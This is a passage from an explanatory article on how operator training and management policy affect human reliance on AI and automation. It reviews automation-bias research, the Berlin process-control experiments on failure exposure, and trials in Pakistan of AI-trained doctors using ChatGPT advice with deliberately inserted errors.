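# Operator training and management policy in the long-term adoption of trustworthy AI

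## What operators do, how reliance goes wrong and why time matters

An organisation shapes how its staff use an AI system after deployment mainly through operator training and management policy. An operator is a person who uses or supervises an AI or automated system at work and can accept, correct or stop what it does, such as a doctor reading a suggested diagnosis or a pilot watching an autopilot. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use and decides how its operators are trained. Its management policy covers permitted use, staffing, checking, incentives, monitoring and incident reporting. Much of the vocabulary for this subject predates present-day AI and comes from psychologists and engineers who studied people supervising machines in cockpits, control rooms and factories.

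### Trustworthy systems and the people who use them

Trustworthy AI is AI whose reliability, safety, fairness, transparency and accountability justify relying on it for a stated use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a fuller list in a voluntary guide for organisations, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), which the agency is now revising. The relevant chapter, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

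- validity and reliability
- safety
- security and resilience
- accountability and transparency
- explainability and interpretability
- protection of privacy
- fairness, with harmful bias kept in check

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. Following an international standard, it defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval and under given conditions. An accuracy figure from a test therefore applies to the period and conditions of that test, and is little evidence of how the system will perform in its third year of use in a different building. NIST also counts responsible decisions by deployers and end users among the things that make operation safe, so a system's safety depends partly on people the developer may never meet.

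Operators can over-rely on a system, accepting its output when it is wrong, or under-rely on it, rejecting or ignoring its output when it is right. *Trust in automation*, a much-cited 2004 review by Lee and See, opens with examples of both. The navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected the automated controllers, and the mills lost much of the benefit of automation.

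### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" where the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behavior that can follow. Beliefs about the system influence trust, trust influences the intention to rely on the system, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but use it anyway because they have even less confidence in doing the job by hand.

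Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the system can do in the situation at hand. Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust. They add that good calibration on average is not enough. Suppose a tool reads images from a hospital's old scanner with 99% accuracy and from its new scanner with 80%. A radiologist who trusts it at about 90% throughout is right on average but trusts it too little on the old scanner and too much on the new one. In Lee and See's terms, this trust has poor resolution, because a large change in capability produces little or no change in trust. They also call for specificity, which means that trust applies to particular functions of a system and follows changes in its capability from moment to moment.

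Trust does not rise and fall in proportion to performance. In the studies that Lee and See reviewed, a system's worst behaviour affected trust more than its ordinary behaviour, and a poor start depressed trust even after reliability improved. Distrust persists because people stop using the system and so never see it perform well. A small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant one, and people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand.

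That last finding gives training a role. Lee and See advise deployers to teach operators how reliable the system should be, what governs its behaviour, what it was designed for and which situations make it less reliable. Their rule for designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." Such knowledge is now usually called AI literacy, which means the knowledge and skill needed to use an AI system with an understanding of its uses, limits and risks. A more demanding method is failure exposure, in which trainees experience real or simulated system failures instead of only hearing about them. Whether either can prevent over-reliance has to be tested by experiment.

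### Misuse, disuse and abuse

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) sorts the ways people deal with automation into four categories, including use, misuse and disuse. Use means that the operator voluntarily turns the system on or off. Misuse means relying on the system too much, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse means neglecting or underusing the system, commonly because of false alarms.

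False alarms are hard to avoid when the fault is rare. In an invented example, a fault occurs once in 1,000 checks, and the alarm catches every fault but also goes off in 1% of healthy checks. In 1,000 checks it will sound about eleven times, and about ten of those alarms will be false. An operator who learns from this to ignore the alarm is being reasonable, but will one day ignore a real fault. Parasuraman and Riley criticize designers who set the balance between false alarms and missed faults without considering how rare the fault is.

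Parasuraman and Riley's fourth term, abuse, applies to designers and managers. It means automating functions, and introducing the automation, without due regard for the consequences for human performance. The operator is left with whatever tasks were not automated. Parasuraman and Riley argue that abuse can itself promote misuse and disuse. An investigator who finds that an operator stopped paying attention must therefore also ask who designed a job that made attention so hard to sustain.

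### Errors of omission and commission

Over-reliance produces two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not report it. A commission error is following a system's wrong recommendation, often despite visible evidence against it. Researchers attribute both to automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both errors in the laboratory. Eighty undergraduates flew simulated flights on a desktop computer, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this half that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. On average,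 students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six events that the aid failed to announce.

Even so, the aided students did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided students. Their whole advantage came from the 88 events on which the aid was right. By subtraction, they got between five and six of the other twelve right, while the unaided students got nearly all of them. A manager looking only at the total would have called the aid a success, but whether it was worth using depends on how serious the errors on those twelve events would have been in a real aircraft.

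Another of Skitka's results casts doubt on managing reliance by asking staff how much they trust the system. The aid announced 94% of events, but the students who used it guessed about 81%. Although they underestimated the aid, relying on it still led them into errors. They were undergraduates earning course credit, and professionals with more at stake might behave differently, but the gap between what people report and what they do recurs in later research.

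A related problem is complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that it occurs under multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. In experiments that Lee and See collected, people whose only task was to monitor the automation detected almost all its failures, while people with other tasks missed many. Experienced pilots showed the same pattern. In one simulation, ten minutes of doing the monitoring by hand substantially improved later detection of failures. Deployers decide through staffing how many duties an operator has at once, so they have some control over complacency.

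Operators are complacent only if they check a system less than its actual error rate warrants. Checking takes time, so an operator who checks a very reliable system only occasionally may be striking a sensible balance, even though some failures will slip through. A single missed error is therefore not proof of complacency.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why monitoring goes badly even with conscientious staff. Bainbridge observed that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to operators. Operators must then handle rare, hard cases without the daily practice that once made those cases manageable.

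She argues that operators who only monitor a process lose several kinds of skill. Manual control decays without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent months watching a screen may perform like a novice when taking over, usually when something is already wrong. Diagnosis decays too, because people retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they forget classroom theory without practice. Operators who have not been controlling the process also lack a current picture of it, which manual operators used to build up by arriving a quarter to half an hour before their shift.

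Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Alarms can replace constant watching, but someone must still notice when the alarm system fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a computer is used because it makes better decisions than a human, the operator has no sound basis for checking each decision and can only judge whether it looks acceptable.

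She recommended a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, if that was impossible, practice on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of set responses. She concluded that the most successful systems, which seldom need a human, "may need the greatest investment in human operator training". Few budgets reflect this, because it is easy to justify cutting training for operators who are hardly ever needed.

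What she described is now called deskilling, which means losing the ability to do a task unaided after doing it for a time with a machine's help. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) extend the worry to large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. They grant that becoming slower at mental arithmetic through using a calculator matters little, because the calculator is very reliable and the skill is narrow. But language models help with writing, judgement and critical reasoning all at once, and people need those same abilities to notice a model's mistakes.

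### The arithmetic of a better system

A short formula shows how these human effects combine with the quality of the machine:

**undetected errors = cases × (1 − system accuracy) × (1 − share of errors the operator catches)**

A more accurate system can let more errors reach customers or patients if its operators become less watchful. In an invented example, a system handles 100 cases a day with 98% accuracy, so it makes two errors a day. Its operators catch 90% of them, so 0.2 errors a day get through, or one every five days. The deployer then installs a version with 99.5% accuracy, which makes one error every two days. The operators now seldom see a mistake, and they relax until they catch only half. As a result, 0.25 errors a day get through, or one every four days, even though the system makes a quarter as many errors as before.

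The break-even catch rate in this example is 60%. Above that, the new version is still an improvement, even if operators become considerably less vigilant. Accuracy, the figure that suppliers advertise, is therefore not enough to determine whether a new version is an improvement, though the formula does not show that better systems generally make things worse. The catch rate is harder to measure because somebody has to find the errors that operators missed, through audits, planted test cases or later outcomes.

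The formula needs a separate term for under-reliance. If operators of the 99.5% system wrongly overrule 1% of its correct outputs, they add about one new error a day, four times as many as they miss in the example. A campaign to make staff more suspicious can easily do more harm than the mistakes it was meant to stop. The formula also counts all errors equally, so a deployer whose rare errors are fatal should weight those errors more heavily.

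### What changes over the years

All the numbers in the formula change over time. A software update can change accuracy overnight, while operators' trust is still based on their experience of the old version. Accuracy can also drift without an update when the system is used in new conditions, such as with different patients, equipment or weather. NIST describes ongoing testing or monitoring as the usual way to confirm that a deployed system still performs as intended.

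The catch rate depends on habit as well as skill. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a study of how people revise their view of an AI after feedback, separates three failures that a single trust score would not distinguish. Feedback may leave a person's stated belief unchanged, change it too little, or change it without changing how much the person relies on the AI. One possible explanation is that repeated use settles people's expectations, though the paper also allows that participants may tire of answering the same question. If habit is the cause, operators may believe a memo saying that the system has got worse at some task and still use it as they did before.

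The effects of staff turnover appear more slowly. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of 1983 were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A deployer may see no harm from deskilling for years, then lose its last experienced people within a short time. Newcomers also pick up their colleagues' opinion of the system. Lee and See advise trainers to take account of gossip and informal talk so that operators' understanding matches what the system can do.

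Once a system has run well for a year, managers under pressure to cut costs have grounds to give each operator more cases or a second duty, and people miss failures in those conditions. Training and audits are also easy to cut because no one sees the errors they prevent.

Incident records offer some evidence on the wider trend. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 reports in the public AI Incident Database, and counted a case as over-reliance only where all three agreed. From 2015 to 2025 the number of such cases rose as AI spread, and they made up a sustained share of all reported incidents. Press attention affects what people report, so the counts are a rough guide, but they don't show the problem fading as people get used to the technology.

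### An objection to calibrating trust

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, question whether calibrated trust is the right aim. They describe a hiker at a fork in the trail with a thunderstorm coming. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it. The hiker follows the advice, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker's trust was well placed, but the decision turned out badly because distance was not the only thing that mattered.

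Benk and Sokol argue that calibrating trust requires that someone can tell whether the output was correct, that the standard of correctness doesn't change, and that the goals and options are already known. These conditions hold in what decision theorists call small-world problems. In large-world problems, people are still working out what they want, and using the AI may change what they want. Deciding whether to trust the machine is then only one way of handling uncertainty, alongside following a rule, taking small steps or waiting. Benk and Sokol would rather have AI tools help people work out what the decision is about.

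The critique itself accepts calibration for well-defined problems and objects only to its use elsewhere. Whether a growth is in the bowel or a pedestrian is on the road has a definite answer, even if it comes late. The human factors tradition also never aimed at trust for its own sake. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), on explainable AI, restates the aim as appropriate reliance, and the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes measures of appropriate reliance from measures of trust and of how often people follow the advice. For decisions whose results take years to arrive, *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) proposes checking the assumptions and the quality of the evidence in the meantime.

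That proposal is theoretical, and it covers only the parts of a decision that somebody can check. The objection still largely applies to open-ended office work. When a manager asks a language model for a market strategy, nobody can assign a value to the formula's accuracy term, and "share of errors caught" has no clear meaning. A deployer can still require staff to verify the strategy's figures and sources, but a strategy can pass that check and still address the wrong question.

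## A process-control experiment: letting trainees see the system fail

Letting trainees see a system fail takes more effort than warning them that it can. Someone has to build a simulator, program faults into it and release operators from their normal work to practise. In the 2000s, psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology began testing whether the extra effort was worthwhile, using a simulated control task and an automated aid that they could make fail at chosen times.

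### The task and the aid

Participants supervised a spacecraft's life-support system in a computer simulation called AutoCAMS. The system normally kept the cabin's oxygen, pressure and temperature within range automatically. Occasionally a valve leaked or jammed, or a sensor broke, and participants had to identify the fault and order the right repair. They also had to attend to two smaller tasks, recording a reading every minute and clicking on an icon as soon as it appeared.

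The aid raised an alarm when it detected a fault, then displayed a diagnosis and a list of actions to take. The experimenters could test for omission errors by having the aid miss a fault, and for commission errors by having it give a wrong diagnosis. All participants had first learned to find faults by hand, so they knew how to check the aid.

The simulator hid the tank levels, flow rates and graphs until the operator clicked on them, and then showed each one for ten seconds. The click log therefore recorded what each person had looked at. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, worked out which readings an operator would need to verify each diagnosis, and scored participants on the share they opened:

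**verification score = relevant readings opened ÷ relevant readings for that diagnosis**

An operator who opened three of four relevant readings would score 0.75, and one who accepted the diagnosis without opening any would score 0. A low score meant that the participant had not followed the experimenters' instruction to cross-check, though it did not prove complacency.

### Wrong diagnoses in training

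The first training experiment had 24 participants. The experimenters warned all of them that the aid could fail, but only some encountered wrong diagnoses while practising with it. In the test that followed, these participants checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), the aid gave a wrong diagnosis near the end, and five participants (21%) followed it. That is too few for a good estimate of how many errors the training prevented. These five had generally been checking less all along.

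The training made participants warier of the aid's diagnoses but not of the absence of an alarm. When no alarm was showing, those who had seen wrong diagnoses looked at the system no more often than the others. This result came from an exploratory analysis, so the Berlin group designed a second experiment to test it.

### Missed alarms in training

Bahner and colleagues recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one for not following the procedure. As before, everyone was told that the aid could fail. For half the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter gave feedback after each 20-minute unit so that nobody overlooked the misses. For the others, the aid worked perfectly.

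The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

| Measure in the test | Warned only | Warned and met missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault appeared | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
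| Average verification score | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The training greatly reduced omission errors at the first missed alarm. By the second, the students who had only heard a warning had almost caught up, because they had now experienced a miss during the test. Failure exposure let trainees learn from a miss in a classroom instead of on the job. This matters a great deal where the first undetected fault could kill someone, and much less where mistakes do little harm and people notice them soon. The groups were small, so one person changes these percentages by about ten points.

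Experiencing missed alarms had no measurable effect on how thoroughly participants checked diagnoses. Over the first nine faults, both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings. At the end, about three-quarters of all participants accepted the wrong diagnosis. The groups are harder to compare on these commission errors than on checking, because by then the aid had missed two faults for everyone. Still, most participants followed its diagnosis shortly after those misses.

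Individual habits predicted the commission errors much better than training did. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had an average verification score of 0.89 on the earlier faults, compared with 0.49 for those who accepted it. People who made one type of error were not more likely to make the other.

Together, the two experiments suggest that people learn about the particular kind of failure they have met. Bahner and colleagues see a good side to this specificity, which Lee and See had asked for, because a faulty alarm is not in itself evidence of faulty diagnoses. But it makes more work for training managers, who have to include failures of every function in the syllabus. If the finding carries over to medicine, radiologists who practise on tumours that a tool failed to mark would become better at searching unmarked scans, but no better at rejecting a wrong label on a marked one. A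 syllabus also cannot include failures that nobody has foreseen, which was Bainbridge's objection to relying on simulators.

### Growing experience with the aid

A long run of correct advice might undo the effect of an early failure. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, describe two feedback loops. In one, each correct diagnosis raises trust and makes checking seem less necessary, and if less checking has no bad consequences, the operator checks even less. In the other, a failure lowers trust and leads the operator to check more again.

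To compare the two, Manzey and colleagues had 88 engineering students use a version of the aid that also carried out the repair once the operator confirmed the diagnosis. Half of the students met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Every student then received either five or twenty correct diagnoses, over half an hour or two hours, before a wrong one at the end. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had.

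Trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about twenty correct diagnoses to recover, but checking did not decline as trust returned. Over the two-hour session, students who had experienced the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, against 92.0% for the others. An operator can therefore regain trust in a system and still keep checking it. As in Skitka's experiment, what people said about the aid poorly predicted how they used it.

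Students did not make more errors after a longer run of correct advice. Among those who had not yet seen the system fail, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did after twenty. The difference is too small to show that experience helped, but it does not support the idea that complacency keeps growing, at least within two hours.

### Looking without seeing

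Opening the right readings was not always enough. In another experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 42 students worked with one of three versions of the aid, and 14 worked without it. While the aid was right, it raised the share of correct diagnoses from 81–86% to nearly 100%. When it gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students followed it. Of the 14 students without the aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

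Eleven of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Judging by the timing of their clicks, students who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the diagnosis, while those who missed it moved on at their usual pace.

In the experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation straight after the final decision and asked what the readings had shown. Five of the eleven students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the necessary readings, but four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three reported a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the actual flow was much lower. Only one student followed the aid despite knowing that the evidence contradicted its diagnosis.

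Many organisations check their reviewers by logging whether they opened the file or ticked the box. This evidence suggests that such logs can show that a check was missed but not that anyone paid attention. Asking operators to enter what a reading shows before they see the diagnosis might work better, though the Berlin group did not test that.

The three versions of the aid also differed in how much they left to the operator. One gave only a diagnosis, another added a list of actions, and the most automated version carried the actions out. After the experimenters removed the aid, students who had used the most automated version were slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level in range than they had been at the start, while the other students had improved with practice. None of the groups got worse at diagnosis. This decline in control is a weak sign of deskilling, but it appeared after only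 two hours of help, and only in the part of the job that the students had stopped doing.

### Can training prevent automation bias?

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, written after the first two Berlin experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Manzey was also an author of the Berlin experiments, so the review and the experiments do not come from rival groups.

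Much of the conflict disappears if "prevented" means "eliminated", because no training in these experiments eliminated errors. Even after encountering missed alarms, 18% of students overlooked the next one. The experiments also support what the review says about instructions, since every participant was explicitly warned and many still followed a wrong diagnosis. Operators who practise with an aid that never fails mostly learn that it is reliable.

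But the review's wording is too strong if it means that training makes no difference. Two errors instead of nine is a large reduction, and a deployer would want it even though two remain. Manzey and colleagues themselves suggested, two years after the review, that operator training include practical experience of failures. A fairer conclusion is that warnings do little by themselves, and that exposing trainees to failures reduces the errors they rehearse without making them generally vigilant.

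### Disclosed limits and confidence scores

AI products today often come with a description of their limits, which is closer to the Berlin warnings than to failure exposure. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* tested such descriptions on 418 members of the British public, who judged 15 predictions by an AI that classified skin lesions. Before they started, one group saw how slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's answer. Others saw only examples of confident or unconfident predictions, or no examples.

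The demonstration had a small and inconsistent effect. Compared with seeing no examples, it changed only three of six measures of how well people's trust in individual predictions matched the AI's performance, and it did not reliably change their trust in the system as a whole. The set of 15 cases a person saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well their case-by-case trust was calibrated, and the introductory material accounted for about another 3%.

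Part of that gap comes from how the study measured calibration. It compared people's trust with the AI's performance, mostly on the cases they saw, and that performance differed between the sets of cases regardless of what people thought of them. The figures for the raw trust ratings were much closer, at 6.4% for the cases and a further 5.4% for the introduction.

Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either. The researchers did not tell participants which predictions were right, so participants had little chance to recognise the system's failures and learn from them.

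In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 participants saw an AI's answer to a visual puzzle and its stated confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and immediately found out if it was. The AI was right half the time and the puzzle contained no clue, so participants could do well only by learning what the confidence scores meant. The AI was overconfident for some participants and underconfident for others. Over 50 rounds, the accuracy of participants' judgements rose from 55% to 87% with the overconfident AI and from 62% to 88% with the underconfident one.

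To explain the learning, Li and Steyvers fitted a model in which people translate the AI's stated confidence *c* into their own estimate *v* of the chance that it is right:

**log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))**

Here *b* is a person's baseline trust and *w* is the weight they give the confidence score. After each round, both change in proportion to the prediction error, which is 1 − *v* if the AI was right and −*v* if it was wrong. For *w*, the model also multiplies the error by log(*c* / (1 − *c*)). The typical participant began with *b* at 0.60 and *w* at 0.69, so they took a stated confidence of 90% to mean about an 89% chance of being right. If such an answer turns out wrong and both values change at an illustrative rate of 0.18, *b* falls to 0.44 and *w* to 0.34, and the person then reads "90%" as about 77%.

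A wrong answer at 50% confidence would have lowered *b* but not changed *w*, because log(*c* / (1 − *c*)) is zero there. If the model is right, people learn how much to trust a confidence score from cases where the score is far from 50%. A trainer who wants staff to discount an overconfident system should therefore show them mistakes it made with high confidence rather than ones near 50%.

People found it much harder to learn that a signal meant the opposite of what they expected. In a version where high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, accuracy reached only 69%, and 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other versions. By the end, those who failed were more or less ignoring the confidence score, although they could have done better by treating high confidence as a sign of error.

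Few workplaces offer feedback like this. A doctor may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right, and may never hear about a patient who went elsewhere. Training on old cases with known outcomes can provide this feedback, as long as the cases resemble those the operator will see.

### From two hours to several years

The Berlin participants were engineering students, unlike the practising doctors in the later trials in Pakistan. Manzey and colleagues thought the students were reasonably similar to the people who run such systems. Only students who had passed a test of fault-finding skills took part in the 2012 experiments. They had no years of habit to overcome, but they also had no professional responsibility for a real crew.

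A more serious limitation is that the sessions lasted only a few hours, while over-reliance and loss of skill usually develop over months and years, as Manzey and colleagues acknowledge. The aid failed again within two hours of the early failure, and nobody retested the students weeks later. The aid also failed often. It got three of 14 faults wrong in the missed-alarm experiment, whereas an operator of a good industrial system might go a year without seeing it fail.

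The experiments therefore support letting operators see the system fail before they start work, but they do not show whether to repeat the exercise every month or every five years. A deployer could find out how often it is needed by planting test faults in routine work and recording when operators begin to miss them.

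## Three trials with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan

The Berlin participants were students working with an aid built for the laboratory. A team led from Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan has since run three randomised trials with qualified doctors and ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. All the doctors had already taken a course in using such systems. The first trial measured how much a language model helps trained doctors, the second measured how much worse they do when its advice is wrong, and the third tested whether a warning signal beside the advice helps.

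### The course and the cases

Doctors in the first two trials had 20 hours of training, and the third trial required at least 10. The course taught what language models can do, how to word requests to them (prompting) and how to evaluate their answers critically. According to *LUMS Faculty Study on AI-Assisted Diagnosis Published in Nature Health*, a Lahore University of Management Sciences news item on the first trial, this included recognising the AI's mistakes.

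In each trial the doctors had about 75 minutes for up to six written cases. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the diagnosis they thought most likely, and the next steps they would take. Reviewers graded the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

The second trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, gives the final diagnosis the most weight in scoring. The most accurate final diagnosis earns 18 points, a reasonable alternative earns nine, and each correct item elsewhere earns at most one. An earlier plan for the trial, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave the best final diagnosis only two points. A doctor who adopts a wrong diagnosis from the AI therefore loses a much larger share of the total score under the later scheme.

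### What the model added

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports the first trial, in which 60 doctors were given either ordinary reference resources alone or those resources plus GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Among the 58 who finished, doctors with the model scored an average of 71.4% per case and those without it 42.6%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 27.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (CI) of 22.8 to 32.2. Both groups took about ten minutes per case, so the model saved no measurable time.

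GPT-4o working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. The doctors must have missed or rejected some good advice, or failed to get it out of the model. But they did better than the model in 31% of cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, the computer scientist who led the trials, said that these cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the AI seemed to have missed.

*Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (Qazi, 2026), a talk abstract, credits the literacy course with the 27.5-point improvement. The trial cannot support that claim, because the doctors in both groups had taken the course and differed in whether they had the model. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), describes the same design, in which all the doctors receive training and only access to ChatGPT is randomly assigned.

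*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) provides a little evidence that the course helped. It reports a similar trial in the United States with doctors who had not taken such a course. According to the review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score among the 50 American doctors was 76% with a model and 74% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points above the doctors using conventional resources. The American doctors therefore gained about an eighth of the model's advantage, compared with about 70% for the doctors in Pakistan.

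Training may explain some of that contrast, but the two groups also differed in other ways. Without a model, the American doctors scored far higher than the Pakistani doctors, and people who are surer of their own answer have less reason to accept someone else's. Being more willing to accept advice also helps only when the advice is good.

### Wrong advice in half the cases

The second trial tested what happens when the AI's advice is bad. Of the 44 doctors, 22 could consult GPT-4o's unmodified recommendations, and the other 22 could consult versions in which the researchers had inserted errors in three of the six cases. The errors were meant to be subtle but clinically significant, and detectable by trained doctors. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, NEJM Clinician's summary for doctors.

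The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports these results:

| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted gap (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of the top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

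These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups had sound advice:

**average gap = ½ × gap on cases with wrong advice + ½ × gap on cases with right advice**

If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the adjusted gap on the three cases with errors was about 28 points. That gap would be smaller if encountering errors also made doctors doubt the sound advice, because part of the overall loss would then come from the cases with sound advice.

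Not all of that gap is harm caused by the AI. For example, if doctors scored 60% on a case alone, 90% with right advice and 60% with wrong advice, the gap between right and wrong advice would be 30 points, even though doctors given wrong advice did no worse than those working alone. Qazi's abstract describes the comparison group as unassisted, but those doctors also had ChatGPT. The trial would have needed another group without AI to separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice.

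*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, counted only errors that people would have been unlikely to make without the AI's input. It put automation bias "in its purest form" at about 7%. This figure is smaller than the Lahore result but does not contradict it, because the tasks were different. The difference shows how much the apparent size of the problem depends on the comparison used.

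The doctors might also have followed the same bad advice from a colleague. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the source was an AI or a human specialist. If that holds for wrong advice too, some of what the Lahore team measured is ordinary deference to a consultant. A hospital would still have to address that deference, but teaching doctors about the particular quirks of language models would be only part of the remedy.

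### Does the second trial show that training fails?

Some commentators have concluded from the second trial that training does not work. Ashoo (2026) wrote in a doctor's newsletter, *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, that AI literacy training "made no difference in automation bias". Another newsletter, AI-Rx, made a stronger claim: "This isn't an education problem. It's a neurobiology problem."

But all 44 doctors had taken the course. The trial shows that wrong advice still does harm after training, and it leaves open how much more harm the advice would have done without it. In the same way, a study of crashes in which every driver wore a seat belt could not show how many lives seat belts save. The missing quantity is a difference between two losses:

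**harm prevented by training = loss among untrained doctors − loss among trained doctors**

The trial measured only the second loss, 14.0 points. The course halved the harm if untrained doctors would have lost 28 points, but had no effect if they would have lost 14. It may even have increased the harm, because teaching doctors what a model can do and how to prompt it may lead them to consult it more often. The published results are consistent with all three possibilities.

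A mammography experiment shows why a comparison group matters. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The smaller fall among the most experienced, 37 points compared with 60, suggests that experience gives substantial but incomplete protection. If the study had recruited only experienced readers, their 37-point fall might have been taken as proof that experience doesn't help.

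He, Li and colleagues (2025) show how a trial can separate the effect of training from that of access to AI. In a field experiment on lung cancer diagnosis, they varied whether 336 medical students had AI in their training, in their practice or in both. AI in training and AI in practice each improved diagnosis on its own, and students who had both were the most accurate. The AI used in training taught the students about lung cancer, so the result does not show that AI literacy courses work.

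For the Lahore question, this design would have four groups: trained and untrained doctors, each given either error-free or flawed advice. The researchers would need to assign the training at random, since doctors who volunteer for a course may already be more careful. A hospital could do this at little extra cost by training half its staff in spring, testing everyone, and training the other half in autumn.

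A trial to measure how much harm training prevents would need more doctors than the second trial had. The second trial's confidence interval extends nearly six points either side of the estimate. If the untrained groups were the same size and their scores varied as much, the estimate of the harm prevented would be uncertain by about eight points either way. A trial of 88 doctors would probably detect the effect of a course that cut the loss from 28 points to 14, but could easily miss the effect of one that cut it from 20 to 14.

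Ashoo also cites an experiment in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information written by GPT-4o. The experiment cannot substitute for the missing group because its participants and task were different, but it supports Ashoo's more cautious conclusion that nobody can assume physician review and AI education alone will provide reliable protection. The second trial shows that a course certificate is not a sufficient safeguard, but it doesn't help managers decide whether to pay for the course at all or replace it with failure exposure.

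### A traffic light for each recommendation

Another option is to change how the advice is shown to doctors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 72 trained doctors using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a newer model. Three of the six recommendations again contained deliberate errors. A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves people free to choose. This one had two parts, an anchor and a colour. The anchor was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, shown at the top of the panel to set expectations. Below it, each recommendation had a numerical rating and a red, orange or green light.

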